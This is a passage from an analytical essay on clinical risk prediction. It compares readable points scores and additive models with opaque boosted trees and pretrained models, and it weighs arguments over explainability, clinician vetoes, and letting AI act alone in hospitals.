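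The additive model also learned that asthma was protective, but its developers could see the curve and delete it. Deleting it would probably lower the model's AUROC on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. Some of the accuracy a hospital loses by correcting a model therefore comes from patterns that shouldn't guide care.

### How a points score and an additive model calculate risk

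A points score gives whole-number points for each measurement and converts the total into a risk. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to build a points score that predicts death in hospital from 15 measurements in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The table shows how the score works for an invented patient.

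| Measurement | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 77 | 11 |
| On a ventilator | Yes | 9 |
| Highest blood urea nitrogen (raised when the kidneys are failing) | 30 | 5 |
| Lowest breathing rate | 15 | 5 |
| Urine output | 900 mL | 5 |
| Metastatic cancer | No | 0 |
| The other nine measurements | – | 15 |
| **Total** | | **50** |

The scorecard converts 50 points into a risk of 12.7%. Metastatic cancer adds 10 points, which would raise the risk to 29.8%. If a nurse finds that the cancer was recorded by mistake, she can take off the 10 points and look up the correct risk, which she couldn't do by subtracting a SHAP bar. The same 10 points add much less risk for a healthier patient, whose risk would rise from 0.3% at 15 points to 1.1% at 25.

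A generalised additive model replaces the steps with curves, so that risk can rise gradually with age. It adds up the curves' values as log-odds:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

In the pneumonia data, the baseline was about −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. An age of 86 added about 0.35, and very low blood pressure added as much as 1.00. If asthma subtracted 0.30 (an invented figure), an 86-year-old with asthma and very low blood pressure would have a total of −1.15, or a risk of 24%. Deleting the asthma term would raise the risk to 30%, and redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.30 would raise the risk to 37%. The right figure can't be determined from the records, so doctors have to supply it.

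An additive model can also include a few terms for pairs of measurements. In the pneumonia model, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients, which separate curves for age and cancer couldn't show. Opaque models can combine many more measurements at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such combinations dominate, but remain competitive on data arranged in a table.

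### Rudin's argument and the 2019 review

The best-known case for using only readable models in high-stakes decisions is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on the points scores above, argues that explaining opaque models after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. The 2019 journal version calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements. It recommends opaque models for high-stakes decisions only where absolutely necessary, and says most developers never try to build a readable one.

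That complaint is hard to answer, since a developer who hasn't built a readable model can't know how much less accurate it would have been. But the wider argument holds only if a readable model of similar accuracy exists for the task. If none does, somebody still has to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for readability.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, gathered 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in AUROC was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.18 on a logarithmic scale. For a model with an AUROC of 0.75, that interval is about 0.03 either way. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the same scale, enough to raise an AUROC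 of 0.75 to 0.81. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore seems to have come from flawed comparisons.

The review is weaker evidence about how accurate readable and opaque models are today. The most common "machine learning" method in it was the classification tree, which is readable when small. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and all of them appeared in 2016 or 2017.

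### Accuracy gaps in recent hospital data

Explainable models are now usually compared with gradient boosting, an opaque method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared it with additive models and logistic regression on intensive care patients in Dresden and Boston. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) includes a smaller comparison on 2,353 intensive care stays. *Artificial intelligence predicts recurrent autoimmune hepatitis after liver transplantation* and *A machine learning–driven and explainable prediction model for in-hospital mortality* cover narrower groups of patients.

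| Outcome predicted | Readable model (AUROC) | Boosted trees (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, Dresden | 0.893 (additive) | 0.897 |
| Death in intensive care, Boston | 0.876 (additive) | 0.885 |
| Death in hospital, 2,353 intensive care stays | 0.823 (logistic regression) | 0.855 |
| Return of autoimmune hepatitis after a liver transplant | 0.747 (logistic regression) | 0.674 |
| Death in hospital, patients with diabetes and heart failure | 0.726 (logistic regression) | 0.917 |

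The first two rows are the best evidence, because the datasets are large and the readable model is modern. In these rows, boosted trees would correctly order only about 5 to 9 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients than the readable model. In the third row, the confidence intervals overlap widely. The last row is a suspicious outlier. Its AUROC of 0.917 is hard to reconcile with the same model's 75% accuracy on test patients, and its predicted risks had only 14% less error than giving everyone the average risk.

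Reviews of particular conditions also disagree. For predicting which stroke patients will do badly even though doctors reopen the blocked artery, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* found an average AUROC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, probably because of small samples. For predicting leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* found 0.775 for regression and 0.846 for machine learning, but only two machine-learning studies contributed and the difference could be due to chance.

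Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, explain why the gaps are often small. Hospital datasets tend to have few patients, noisy measurements, and a short list of predictors whose effects are roughly additive. Flexible models then have little extra structure to capture and a lot of noise they can overfit.

*A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) reported a larger gap. On surgical patients, boosted trees reached 0.849, while logistic regression and another tree method reached 0.809 to 0.821. A gap of about 0.03 could matter if it held up, but logistic regression is often not the most accurate readable model. In the pneumonia data, the additive model closed a similar gap and stayed readable.

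Hospitals should also compare a readable model with what they use now. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) found that boosted trees predicted falls better than a readable points tool, but the points tool was still substantially better than the hospital's existing one.

### Moving a model to another hospital

Readable models may have an advantage when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere. Bohlen and colleagues tested models for predicting death that were developed in Boston on Dresden patients, and vice versa, and all of them became less accurate. Logistic regression lost about 0.06 of AUROC and a neural network lost 0.10 to 0.12. An additive model was the most accurate in both directions. Boosted trees needed about 4,250 Dresden patients before they did better without added Boston records, while the additive model needed 1,250.

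Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, and a larger comparison found that boosted trees can generalize well across hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested them at 115 US hospitals, where their median AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.775 for APACHE IVa, an established statistical score. But among patients with no recorded coma score, APACHE did better than the opaque boosted trees (0.795 to 0.768) because it includes its own neurological assessment.

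Comparing models across papers is much less reliable than comparing them within one paper. Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.873 for the same APACHE score in the same US database, and their result presumably differs because they selected patients differently.

### Where readable models fall behind

The loss of accuracy from making a model readable is easiest to see with images, free text and signals such as heart tracings, where Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior. A scorecard can give points for a lactate of 4 because that value means much the same thing in every patient. Scoring each pixel of a chest X-ray would be useless, because a pixel means nothing without the pixels around it.

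A clinician can sometimes read the image and enter the result into a simple model. *Information rather than architecture* compared ten types of model for diagnosing, rather than predicting, precancerous changes of the cervix. None beat logistic regression. Adding the clinician's assessment of the images raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.689 to 0.757, far more than any change of model did. An opaque model could instead analyse the images and supply one number to the simple model, but then part of the score would no longer be interpretable.

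Large pretrained models, which are trained on the records of many patients and then adapted to particular predictions, are another exception. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) includes results from a public benchmark on which a pretrained model predicted admission to intensive care with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.799 for boosted trees and 0.701 for logistic regression. Using logistic regression instead of the pretrained model would lower the AUROC by about 0.15, a serious loss of accuracy. On the same benchmark, though, logistic regression was the best of the three at predicting new diagnoses, with an average of 0.749 against 0.707 for the pretrained model.

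Some of the pretrained model's lead may depend on how developers prepare the data for the models it is compared with. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmark but grouped the record's codes into 388 categories and counted how often each appeared. In the main comparison, models using these counts had the highest AUROC on five of eight tasks, a system of language models had the highest on the other three, and the pretrained model had the highest on none. The counts are easy to read, but the programs that turn them into predictions are opaque, even though Gao and colleagues call the count-based models interpretable. The result therefore supports using simple data more than it supports using readable models.

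Pretrained models may also predict further ahead. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), they predicted cancer three years in advance better than boosted trees did one year in advance, although those boosted trees used only recorded diagnoses. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes a model trained on Epic's records that simulates a patient's possible future timelines, so one model can predict many outcomes. A hospital using points scores would need a separate score for each outcome.

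### What a readable model can still get wrong

People can read a rule without noticing that it is wrong. Researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project had readable models and medical experts, and they caught the asthma rule. But they missed two similar patterns that the additive model later showed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

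Bohlen and colleagues found a newer example. Low levels of albumin, a blood protein, usually go with a higher risk of death. The Boston models learned this pattern, but the Dresden models learned the opposite. A doctor who knew the usual pattern would notice the problem in the Dresden curve, but couldn't tell from the curve what had gone wrong in the data. Developers can prevent some of these errors by forcing a curve to move in only one direction, if someone already knows which direction is right. Zhu and colleagues did this for four measurements, which made their scores more accurate on patients from other hospitals.

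*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that equally accurate additive models can have noticeably different curves. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that best fits medical knowledge. But experts may instead choose the version that matches what they already believe, then treat its curves as evidence for those beliefs. Like SHAP bars, the curves don't show what treatment would do.

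A doctor can't check every term of a very long model. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of readmission within 30 days, which matched boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784) but had 4,456 terms. At five seconds a term, reading them all would take over six hours. Even the hundred or so that might matter for one patient would take about eight minutes. The paper shows the six largest terms for each of three patients and acknowledges that six terms don't give a full explanation. A doctor who sees only those six is in much the same position as one looking at SHAP bars, although the six numbers are exact parts of the calculation. Most checking of a model this long has to happen before the hospital starts using it.

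A 15-line scorecard is short enough to check on a ward round, but it can be less accurate than a longer one. When Zhu and colleagues cut their score from 40 measurements to 15, its AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.836 at the hospital that supplied the training data, and from 0.864 to 0.859 on patients from other hospitals.

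## Should explainability or human control come first when lives are at stake?

With routine hospital records, a readable model usually predicts almost as well as an opaque one, so a hospital can often have a model that staff can understand and overrule. The choice is harder when the most accurate model is opaque, or when staff have no time to read an explanation or reconsider a recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend towards one. Most of these arguments concern medical AI in general, including diagnosis and treatment advice, so they don't always fully apply to risk scores.

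### The case for putting explanations first

The argument for explanations is that a right to overrule a model is empty without them. In its simplest form, it goes like this:

1. A clinician should overrule a model only if she has a reason to think it is wrong about this patient.
2. She can't have such a reason if she can't see why the model produced its output.
3. Her right to overrule an opaque model therefore gives her no real control.

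Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They worry that clinicians who can't understand why a machine acts as it does will end up merely carrying out interventions that others have proved effective. They argue that rigorous testing alone can't prevent this loss of control.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours treatment X when an opaque model with a better record than human doctors recommends treatment Y. If she stays with X, she knowingly chooses the option that is probably worse. If she switches to Y, she gives up her own judgment without learning what was wrong with it, and she can't fully explain the decision to her patient. Lim and colleagues see this as a threat to her integrity. They conclude that explanations are valuable enough for hospitals to weigh against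 accuracy, but not that they are necessary.

A doctor can have good reason to overrule a model even if she can't see how it works, and the argument is weak where it denies this. Suppose one of two treatments is better, the model picks it for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, they disagree about 260, and the model is right about 180 of those (69%). With no other information, she should defer. But suppose she knows one kind of patient well and gets 95% of those cases right, while the model still gets 90% right. When they disagree about these patients, she is right 68% of the time. Their track records justify overruling the model, and she can know them without an explanation of how it works. In practice, though, doctors rarely know their own track records.

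Explanations are more useful when the doctor knows that the model has used a wrong value, such as a mislabelled lactate result, because they can show her whether the error affected the prediction. She could also find this out by running the model again without the error.

Lim and colleagues also argue that doctors learn from explanations. In one example, a model recommends a different treatment from the one a doctor had in mind, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. They also cite research on cardiac arrest in which a model showed an unexpected link between outcomes and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Researchers then built a new score that included creatinine. These benefits are real, but many go to later patients. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises an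 argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about today's patient, and that the best reason to demand explanations is to improve future care.

### Do approximate explanations count?

A hospital that uses an opaque model can usually get only approximate, post hoc explanations. Lim and colleagues count these as transparent only if they match the model very closely. Hatherley and colleagues, in their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, reply that nobody holds people to this standard. Experts often give reasons that differ from the mental process that produced their judgment, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway.

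That comparison overlooks the fact that a doctor can question a human colleague and learn over the years when to trust her reasons, even though she may rationalise too. Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to justify all her decisions. Her patients would learn nothing from his speeches, because he could make a bad decision sound just as good. A program that writes a plausible case for whatever a model recommends would be equally uninformative.

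Hatherley and colleagues make a better argument based on what they call functional understanding. An explanation provides this if it helps a clinician predict how the model's output would change with different patient data, even if it doesn't copy the model's calculation. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. A hospital could test its own staff this way before relying on an explanation tool.

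They would also add "institutional explanations", which cover who designed the system, how the designers tested it and what they did to avoid bias. This information can help a doctor decide how much to trust the model in general, but it is the same for every patient, so it can't show her which predictions to reject.

### The case for testing the model and keeping a veto

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against putting explanations first in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument has four steps:

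1. Patients need tools and treatments that work, and testing can show that something works before anyone knows how.
2. Medicine already accepts this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
3. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain exposes patients to more errors.
4. Unless explanations bring benefits that offset those errors, a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice".

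Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model saves lives only if clinicians act on its predictions, and that clinicians may reject an opaque model they would have used if they had understood it. If an opaque model flags 80 of 100 patients who will deteriorate and staff act on half of those alerts, 40 patients get help. An interpretable model that flags only 76 would help more patients if staff acted on more than about 53% of its alerts.

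This is a good reason not to choose a model on accuracy alone, but only if staff respond better to readable models. Clinicians evaluated most alerts from the largely opaque TREWS, so they don't necessarily ignore opaque models. In experiments, explanations have improved people's decisions only slightly. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that nobody can assume the more accurate model will do more good, not that readable models are always better.

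Cinà and colleagues object to the comparison with drugs, arguing that medicine requires specialists to operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how a complex device can fail. Blackman and Veerapen, whose view is closer to London's, agree that scanners are a poor comparison for opaque models, since radiologists understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque models with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them and can depart from them. But guidelines usually come with the panel's reasoning, so they are less opaque than this comparison suggests.

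A more serious problem for the drug comparison is that an aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on local patients and records. In the Indiana pilot, the mortality model's positive predictive value was far below the figure its developers reported. Drug trials usually measure whether patients do better, but most tests of prediction models measure only accuracy. London's standard is reasonable, but few prediction models have met it.

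In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar position to London's for different reasons. They think explanations can help people study a model's overall behaviour but are unreliable for individual patients. Clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition. Even a faithful explanation shows how the model reached its output but not whether the output is right.

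Cinà and colleagues answer that this criticism applies mainly to images, where a heat map doesn't show what the model recognised. An entry in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that glucose raised the predicted risk can consider whether that is plausible. This makes explanations more promising for risk scores than for scans, at least when a few entries account for most of the prediction.

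### Does the demand for explanations always cost something?

Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that requiring an algorithm to be explainable can never improve the best achievable performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, and the best member of a subset can at most equal the best member of the whole set.

This is correct, but the loss in accuracy could be zero. The argument is also about the best possible algorithms, while hospitals choose among models that developers have built from limited data. With data from few patients, a developer may find a better model by searching a smaller set, because a very flexible model can fit noise. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers have other ways to prevent this, such as testing a model on data they held back. That is also true, so the loss has to be measured by comparing models directly on each task.

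They make a stronger argument about informed consent. If a doctor has other information besides an AI tool's treatment recommendation, she can use it to assess the recommendation and explain her decision to the patient, even if the tool is opaque. If she has no other information, she couldn't judge the tool's explanation anyway. They conclude that the patient can give informed consent without the tool's explanation in either case. They add that patients often consent to treatment without a full causal explanation, since up to two-thirds receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom.

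Their argument shows that an explanation isn't strictly necessary for consent, but doctors are usually between these two situations. A doctor may know too little to predict a patient's risk herself but enough to notice that the model has used another patient's blood result.

Blackman and Veerapen reject opaque models that act alone, mainly because patients couldn't understand or appeal the decisions. Their acceptance of other opaque models therefore depends on a clinician being free to disagree. To argue against explanations, they cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But that evidence equally weakens the case for relying on a clinician's veto, which protects patients only if clinicians can tell when to use it.

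### Can clinicians be the failsafe?

Regulators often recommend that a clinician review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This keeps patients safe only if clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this assumption is fragile and that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

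One example involves a thyroid scan rather than a risk score. An endocrinologist thinks a nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and even harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, the patient's diagnosis is delayed and the doctor may be liable. A doctor in this position can override the tool, but she has a personal reason to accept an output she believes is wrong.

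Limited time and attention make the problem worse. The law professor Nicholson Price argues that automation bias and rushed working conditions leave clinicians little capacity for careful oversight, particularly in poorly funded hospitals (cited in The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, 2026). AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails. If a model makes one mistake in 200 outputs, a doctor who reviews 20 a day will see about one mistake every ten working days, and a more accurate model would give the doctor even less practice at catching errors.

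Frequent errors don't necessarily make clinicians vigilant either. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers gradually made a heart-sound classifier useless. Only 12.5% of the 48 physicians said, without being asked, that it had got worse.

Some harms are also invisible to anyone who reviews one patient at a time. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that a single reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and calls human review more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection. For example, if a model underestimates risk for elderly women from one minority, each prediction may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes for the whole group.

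Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems, because a public agency can point to the human reviewer instead of dealing with the flaws. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis model that it would not have bought without staff to check the alerts.

Vetoes can be useful despite these arguments. In the Cleveland study of discharge from intensive care, bedside staff could see treatments missing from the model's data. But the arguments do show that a hospital shouldn't count clinical review as protection against an error unless it has measured how often clinicians catch that error.

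Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists what clinicians need for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. An explanation can supply some of the knowledge, but not the time, the authority, or the way to intervene, and reading it takes time. A hospital that buys an explanation tool without giving staff more time may leave them with no more control than before.

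### The case for letting the model act alone

If clinicians can't reliably correct a model, removing them from some decisions might help patients. Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI acting alone may soon provide better care than doctors using AI, at least for some tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their essay. The argument has three steps:

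1. AI already outperforms doctors on some medical tasks and is still improving.
2. When AI is consistently better than people at a task, adding a person to correct it tends to make the results worse.
3. For such tasks, patients would therefore do better if the AI acted alone.

Those who claim that people make the results worse cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone did better. For example, a model might make 1,000 decisions and get 50 wrong. If a doctor corrects 20 of those mistakes but also changes 40 correct decisions to wrong ones, the number of errors rises to 70.

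Most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors concerns language models and diagnosis. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. Written cases leave out much of what doctors do, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes the same limitation but also reports that AI alone can beat people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning.

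In a 2023 randomised trial closer to routine care, a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin is a good candidate for automation because blood sugar readings quickly show whether a dose was right, and the next dose can correct a small mistake. But the trial compared the AI with standard care, so it doesn't show whether requiring a doctor to approve each change would have made the results worse.

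Two of the four authors also have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look closely at which studies they chose, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### What has to stay human?

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. In an October 2026 commentary, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes at length, they argue that treatment decisions are different:

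1. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and this has no single correct answer.
2. Someone must answer for that choice, especially when it departs from what guidelines recommend.
3. AI has no stake in the outcome and can't take ownership of it.
4. Clinicians must therefore keep responsibility for the decision, however accurate AI becomes.

The first step limits what Emanuel and colleagues' evidence can show. Researchers can count wrong diagnoses in an experiment, but they can't count wrong choices between a longer life and a more comfortable one unless they know what each patient wanted. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, made a similar argument in reply to the *JAMA* essay, saying that medicine is more than a collection of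 tasks. The American College of Physicians also tells doctors to use AI output to inform their judgment, never to replace it, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

Accountability is a less convincing reason to have a doctor approve every decision. Parsons and Rodman think that doctors who will answer for the result weigh their options differently, but accountability can also make them defensive, as in the thyroid example. A hospital could also answer for its software's decisions, as it already does for its choice of alert threshold. Parsons and Rodman also say that clinicians really own a decision only when they still reason about it, and by that standard a doctor who approves 50 recommendations in a few minutes has very little ownership of them.

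Whether a model should act alone depends on both its accuracy and what the decision involves. Adjusting insulin towards a target that the patient has already agreed to is mostly a technical problem, unlike deciding whether an exhausted 85-year-old should aim for the same target.

### What to do when doctor and model disagree

Even when a model only advises and a doctor decides, hospitals need to know how to handle disagreements between them. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three common proposals: that the doctor should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor. They argue that none works as a general rule, because the right response depends on what the disagreement is about.

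In a hypothetical case, a 75-year-old patient comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but the patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Small clots may not always need treatment, and the guidelines are inconclusive. An AI system that has performed comparably to doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr Parker prefers close monitoring without treatment.

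This disagreement is partly about facts. The system can compare the patient with many similar people and may recognise a pattern that Dr Parker has missed. The disagreement is also about what the patient wants. Dr Parker knows from talking to the patient that they have had bad experiences with blood thinners and are worried about bleeding again, which the system may not have accounted for. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that both could be wrong, or both partly right. A short course of blood thinners, one of the system's own options, might be better than either proposal.

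A second opinion can help with the factual part. In the earlier example, the model was right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, and they disagreed about 260 patients in 1,000. If the hospital always deferred to the model, it would be right for 180 of those (69%). If a second doctor, also right 80% of the time, assessed these patients without seeing the other opinions, and the hospital followed the majority, it would be right for 208 (80%). The real gain would probably be smaller, because doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. The hospital would also need a second doctor to assess about a quarter of all patients.

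Another doctor can't settle whether this patient should fear a clot or a bleed more. Lim and colleagues quote Kempt and Nagel, who proposed the second-opinion rule, as warning that with an unexplainable system "a disagreement is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". An explanation could at least show whether the system had factored in the earlier bleeding. If it had, Dr Parker would have less reason to reject the recommendation on medical grounds, but she would still need to ask the patient.

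Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreements can be valuable in themselves. A disagreement can prompt a doctor to check something she would otherwise have taken for granted, even if she keeps her original plan. A hospital that aims for fewer overrides could lose this benefit.

### A patient who collapses

In a hypothetical case, a 64-year-old man slumps in his chair two days after surgery. Software connected to his monitor estimates a 70% chance that his heart will stop within minutes and recommends calling the resuscitation team. His nurse thinks he has probably fainted.

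Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard consider opacity especially worrying in emergencies, where teams have to coordinate quick decisions. But the nurse has no time to study an explanation in an emergency. Lim and colleagues, who otherwise favour explanations, accept that the harm from delay may then outweigh the benefit of explaining. They cite research on children whose hearts stopped outside hospital, which found that each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to discharge by 12%. At that rate, a five-minute delay would cut the odds almost in half.

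A hurried look at an explanation may even be harmful. In *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro and two colleagues argue that explanation methods also make mistakes, which people can find only by careful analysis. When there is no time for that, a well-designed opaque model may be ethically better than a poorly designed explainable one. Their analysis is based on interviews with software engineers in cardiology, so it identifies a risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

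London's approach gives a clear answer if the hospital has tested the model on patients like this one. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the team's time, while missing a cardiac arrest could kill the patient. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the nurse should call whenever the risk is above 1%. To justify waiting, she would have to be almost certain that he has fainted.

She is also a poor failsafe, for the reasons Toro-Tobon and colleagues give. She has seconds to decide, and AHRQ notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The useful human control comes earlier, when the hospital tests the model, sets the threshold and trains the staff, and afterwards, when someone reviews the calls. Explanations are also more useful at those times, because reviewers can study them without a patient waiting.

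There is a good case for letting the software call the team itself. The RWJBarnabas hospitals already do something similar with a deterioration score, and the team can stand down if the patient is sitting up and talking. But if this man had refused resuscitation, starting it automatically would violate his decision, however accurate the prediction was. Parsons and Rodman's argument is therefore a weak objection to the automatic call, but a strong one to any system that goes further without someone checking what the patient wanted.

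In an emergency, then, tested performance should come before explanations, and most of the human control has to happen outside the emergency itself.

### A mortality score that prompts a conversation

Patient C, the woman with heart failure and pneumonia, has more time. Her doctor has seen the alert showing a 45% risk and is deciding whether to discuss her wishes.

An explanation may help the doctor find a mistake. If the score depends heavily on a cancer diagnosis that belongs to another patient, she can correct the record and run the model again. But even an accurate explanation of the risk won't help her judge whether patient C would welcome the conversation, or whether to wait until the patient's daughter arrives.

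Lim and colleagues discuss a stranger case from Muralidharan and colleagues, in which an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, partly because he likes badminton. Muralidharan and colleagues think this reason is of no use to Hal. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may stand for an active life, and that his doctor could use it to start a discussion about what he values. That discussion might well help Hal, but his doctor could have asked about his life without the model. The link to an active life is also a guess, and elsewhere in the paper Lim and colleagues warn that doctors who fill in a model's missing reasons may deceive themselves and their patients.

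For patient C, testing the score matters more than explaining it. If the doctor tells her that nearly half of patients like her die or enter hospice within a month, that figure needs to be true at this hospital. An opaque but well-calibrated model is good enough to prompt a conversation, because a false alarm takes some time and may cause some distress, and the doctor can easily decline to start one.

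The larger danger is that staff start using the score for other decisions. If they treat 45% as a reason not to offer her intensive care, the prediction may become self-fulfilling. A busy doctor's veto is weak protection against this. A firm rule that staff may use the score to prompt a conversation, but not to limit treatment, would protect the patient better.

If a hospital did use such a score to decide who got the last intensive care bed, the case for explanations would be much stronger. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" Accuracy?*, argue that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A family that loses a bed because of a score can't challenge the decision without knowing what went into the score. Blackman and Veerapen respond that patients can still understand and appeal the decision of the person who used it. That works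 only if this person made the decision herself, because someone who simply followed the ranking has no reasons of her own to give.

Emanuel and colleagues' evidence gives almost no support for letting software have this conversation alone. Software can remind the doctor or find a time when the daughter is free. But how much treatment to accept near the end of life is the kind of choice that Parsons and Rodman say has no correct answer, and patient C has to live with the result. Her control matters most here. She can refuse or postpone the conversation, or reject the doctor's advice as well as the model's, and an arrangement that gives only the doctor a veto does not account for this.

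### What would the public trade?

The best evidence on public preferences comes from two citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explainability in AI decisions. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that jurors were less likely to put explainability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. They acknowledge that this seems to support London's view that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. Blackman and Veerapen cite the same study as evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones.

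Two juries are too few to represent a whole population, and considering a trade-off in general is different from facing it as a patient. Someone who would choose the more accurate system in a discussion might still feel uneasy if her own doctor recommended surgery and couldn't say why the computer had suggested it. The juries also weighed accuracy against explanations, not against a doctor's right to overrule the model. Their answers therefore support accepting some opacity for better predictions, but don't show that people would give up human control.

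Blackman and Veerapen note that some patients want far more detail than others about their diagnosis and care. A doctor who has time can ask patient C how much she wants to know about where the 45% came from.

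## What do regulators and courts require of the clinician and the model?

Lawmakers have asked for both explainability and human control, but for different people. In the European Union, clinicians must be able to override a high-risk model and hospitals must get enough information to interpret it, but only some patients have a right to an explanation. In the United States, software may be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its recommendations. After a patient has been harmed, courts ask whether the clinician acted reasonably in following or rejecting the model.

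### Oversight under the EU AI Act

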